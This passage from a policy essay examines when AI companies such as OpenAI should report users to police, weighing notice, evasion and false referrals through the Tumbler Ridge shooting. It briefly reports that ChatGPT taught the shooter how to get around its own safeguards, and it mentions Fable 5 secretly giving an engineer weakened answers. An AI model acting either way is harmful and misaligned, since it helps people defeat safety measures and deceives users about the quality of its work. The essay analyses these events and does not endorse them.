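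Secrecy didn't prevent evasion in this case. After the ban, the shooter opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only when the shooter's name became public. Vennavally-Rao (2026) reports in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* that an American journalist obtained some of the conversations and learned that ChatGPT had taught the shooter how to get around its safeguards.

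The harder question is whether affected people have good grounds to object. People in Tumbler Ridge can say that the threshold was too high, but innocent users can say that a lower one would send the police to their homes. In CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026), Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, recalled that earlier automatic checks for child abuse images had flagged parents who photographed their child in the bath, and that no-fly lists had barred innocent people who then struggled to get their names removed.

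To choose between these complaints, people need to know the benefits and harms of a lower threshold. Suppose a high threshold produces 200 referrals a quarter, 10 of which concern people who would have attacked somebody. A lower one produces 2,000 referrals and finds 15 such people. The lower threshold finds five more attackers and reports 1,795 more innocent users, or 359 for each extra attacker. Many people would accept that trade-off if a report led to a short conversation with a trained officer, but fewer would if it led to armed police at the door.

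OpenAI has published only one of the figures needed for this comparison. It made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), but it gave no breakdown by place or outcome and no figure for an earlier quarter. The share of referrals that the police found to be mistaken would not help an attacker. OpenAI would have to get that figure from the police, but it could publish on its own how many accounts it banned for violence without reporting them. It already publishes similar counts, such as the 126,597 reports of suspected child exploitation listed in its *Trust & transparency* for the first half of 2026.

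OpenAI began some of its changes before the shooting became a scandal. O'Leary wrote in a letter on 26 February that the company had revised its criteria with outside experts "several months ago", and that it would have reported the account under the new criteria. OpenAI also promised in the letter to set up a direct contact for Canadian police, improve its detection of banned users who return, and periodically review its automated thresholds. The AI minister, Evan Solomon, responded that the government had "not yet seen a detailed plan", according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April.

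Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports that British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September for failing to warn the police. The following month the company promised a public safety report every six months, starting in early 2027. It also said ChatGPT would be able to end a chat when someone fixates on violence. This measure is visible to the user, but it does not warn a possible victim.

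### When two criteria conflict

Suppose a novelist asks ChatGPT how her character would plan a school shooting, and a reviewer who sees only part of the conversation reports her to the police. The notice and appeal criterion supports telling her at once, since she could clear up the mistake with one email. But nobody knows yet whether the user is a novelist or a real attacker, and the evasion criterion supports silence because telling an attacker might make him destroy evidence or bring the attack forward.

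Silence is the better choice at first. Evasion is part of the decisive criterion, while a lack of notice is only evidence against a policy, and the lives at risk outweigh a delay in clearing the novelist's name. She also has less reason to object to the silence than the engineer who unknowingly received weakened answers from Fable 5, because OpenAI has said publicly that it reports some users and she isn't relying on a false belief about the answers she gets.

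But once the police have decided that she is harmless, telling her no longer helps an attacker, and if her name is still on file, she may need to know. Later notice would most help people whom the police investigate but never contact, since anyone they visit will find out anyway. In its April post, OpenAI offers appeals against enforcement decisions such as bans, but doesn't mention telling people that it has reported them. A fair policy would guarantee notice once the police confirm that it can do no harm. Until then, an outside reviewer could check a sample of referrals on behalf of people who can't yet appeal.

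The same reviewer could also check cases just below the threshold, where the other kind of mistake occurs. In June 2025 about a dozen people at OpenAI knew about the account and disagreed about what to do. Nobody in Tumbler Ridge could appeal the decision not to report it. Publishing the user's name would have been wrong on the evidence OpenAI had then, so a confidential check was the only way for an outsider to question the decision in time.

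A visible measure also had a drawback here. The ban showed the shooter that OpenAI had noticed the account, and the shooter then opened the second account. This means a company can't assume that openness has no drawbacks. It doesn't prove that a hidden response would have worked better, since OpenAI could have both banned the account and called the police.

### Whether public outrage is a poor guide

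Both real cases caused a public outcry, and a critic might argue that criteria which give weight to people's objections will follow the loudest ones. People sometimes reject sound policies and accept bad ones.

Tumbler Ridge shows how public anger can mislead. After the shooting everyone knew that the shooter's account had mattered, but OpenAI's reviewers had to judge it in June 2025 without knowing what would happen. The public also knows who died, but not whom police would mistakenly investigate under a lower threshold for reporting users, because most of those mistakes haven't happened yet. Anger after an attack will therefore push the threshold down whether or not a lower one is better.

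The Meta case suggests that people can also be too tolerant, or at least too slow. The Wall Street Journal had already reported that Meta's chatbots flirted with teenagers, but the passages permitting this were still in Meta's rules when Reuters asked about them.

Outrage is still some evidence that a hidden policy is bad. Suppose half of all hidden policies are bad, and that disclosure causes an outcry over 80% of the bad ones and 40% of the sound ones. An outcry then raises the chance that a policy is bad from 50% to 67%, and a calm reaction lowers it to 25%. An outcry is therefore enough to justify an investigation, but not enough to settle whether the policy is bad.

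The criteria ask whether people have good grounds to object, rather than whether they are angry. One way to find out is to see how a company responds when asked to defend the policy. Meta removed its passages after a few journalists asked about them, before readers could be outraged, and its spokesman agreed with the objection. OpenAI said it decided not to call the police because it had seen no sign of imminent planning and wanted to protect its users' privacy. People can dispute those reasons, but a company can state them in public. OpenAI later said it would now report the account, which shows that it changed its mind but doesn't prove that the old threshold was indefensible given what the company knew at the time.

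One weakness of this method is that a company may abandon a sound policy to escape bad publicity. A withdrawal is therefore stronger evidence when the company explains what was wrong with the policy than when it only apologises. Asking people who have heard both sides also helps. OpenAI could show a group of Canadians its figures on missed attacks and mistaken referrals, let them hear from a victim's family and from someone it had wrongly reported, and ask them where they would set the threshold.

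They might still disagree, since informed people can differ in how they weigh a frightening police visit against a small chance of saving a life. The six criteria can't determine the number. But the figures people would need to discuss it are no use to an attacker, so OpenAI can't cite security as a reason to withhold them.
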